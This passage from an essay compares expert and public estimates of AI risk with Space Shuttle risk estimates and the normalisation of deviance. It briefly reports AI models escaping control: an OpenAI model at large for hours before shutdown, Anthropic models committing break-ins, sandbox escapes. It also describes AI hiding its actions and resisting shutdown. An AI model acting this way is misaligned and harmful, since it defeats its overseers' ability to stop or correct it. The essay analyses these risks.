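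Knowledge could explain the difference. People who have studied how to supervise very capable systems have met the arguments that switching one off might fail, for example because it could hide what it is doing until too late or have an incentive to prevent anyone from stopping it. Someone who has spent the same years making image recognition faster may never have had a reason to question whether switching a system off would work.

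Selection effects could also explain these numbers. People who already fear losing control of AI are more likely to learn terms like "scalable oversight" than people who find the idea silly. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

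The survey included an experiment that might have helped to separate the two. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and no reading had a detectable effect. If people were calm only because they lacked knowledge, a good argument might have shifted their opinions more, but the reading took less than five minutes, which is too little time to learn a field.

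The numbers are also small. About a quarter of the sample knew scalable oversight, so the 15% amounts to three or four people. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people produced them, and the industry averages are consistent with a group of 14. Knowing about instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation) had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the view that risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

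Still, the turn-off statement is one of the few in such surveys that events can test. On 20 September OpenAI's staff stopped the run, but only after the automatic system had failed and the model had been at large for more than two and a half hours. That counts against the words "always" and "just" in the statement. It is not evidence that people will be unable to switch off the AI systems of the next few years, and many of the 41% would presumably say they meant that people will be able to.

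A different audience showed no link between familiarity and worry. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the talk. Before it, their median estimate was a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. People who had read a lot about the subject gave much the same answers as people who had read little.

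If familiarity produced worry, the well-read should have arrived more worried, but differences in who chose to attend can hide a link that exists in the wider population. Someone who has read nothing about the subject and still goes to a talk with that title on a weekday evening is probably anxious already, whereas a well-read person may go out of professional interest. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, and the talk may have changed how people rated their familiarity.

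The talk changed newcomers' estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The median for the whole audience rose to 70%, and newcomers also became more confident in their estimates. In Haslberger and colleagues' study, half an hour with ChatGPT had moved participants the other way. People new to the question seem easy to move in either direction, depending on whether they have just used a helpful chatbot or heard a persuasive author. Experts may have resisted Soares because they knew better or because they had already made up their minds, and ten experts are too few to tell which.

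### Engineers and managers on the Space Shuttle

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check these estimates against outcomes, but risk estimates for the Space Shuttle can be compared with a known record. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

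NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th, in 2003. That is about one loss in every 68 flights. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance is less than one in a million.

Feynman gathered the figures after Challenger's loss, though, and hindsight may have raised some of the engineers' answers. A fairer test counts only the 110 flights that followed, in which NASA lost one shuttle. That result is still about 330 times as likely if the engineers' figure is right as it is if the managers' figure is right.

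The engineers could draw on a base rate as well as their knowledge of the machine. Feynman cited a safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, about one in 24. He thought managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to secure funding, or might have sincerely believed it was that reliable because they and their engineers hardly communicated. OpenAI had a milder case of poor communication in July 2026, when one team's observations from May had not reached the leaders who needed them.

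Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. NPR reported in 2011 that NASA's analysts, looking back at the end of the programme, put the risk on the earliest flights at about 1 in 10.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers as well as managers had come to accept damage to the shuttle's booster seals. Challenger broke up because hot gas escaped past these rubber seals in a booster rocket joint. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. Yet engineers had seen damage to the seals since the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. Each time, they analysed it, concluded that enough safety margin remained and supported the next launch. As shuttles kept coming back, damage that had once been alarming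 became an accepted part of flying, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. The board that investigated Columbia's loss found much the same history with the insulating foam that broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle.

So engineers could estimate the overall risk about right and still accept the particular fault that destroyed the vehicle. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the first 24 flights had a 79% chance of all returning safely, so their safe return was almost no evidence that the seals were sound.

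Something similar may have happened at the AI companies. Anthropic says its earlier safety reports described milder forms of the biased reasoning and recklessness that later ended in break-ins by its models. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue in June after tracing an alert to it. Staff at both companies had seen warning signs and judged them tolerable. But they had not had years to get used to the problem, as the shuttle's engineers had, and a few months of reports are too little to show that a habit had formed.

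AI companies also have no track record comparable to the 2,900 rockets. An engineer estimating the chance of an AI takeover has no count of earlier attempts to start from, which is partly why Christiano's and LeCun's estimates can differ so much. Staff could compile a record of smaller failures, such as how often a model gets out of its sandbox per million runs and how long people take to notice. Anthropic has begun to set up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. If other companies did the same and counted failures in the same way, staff and outsiders could at least be asked to forecast next year's number.
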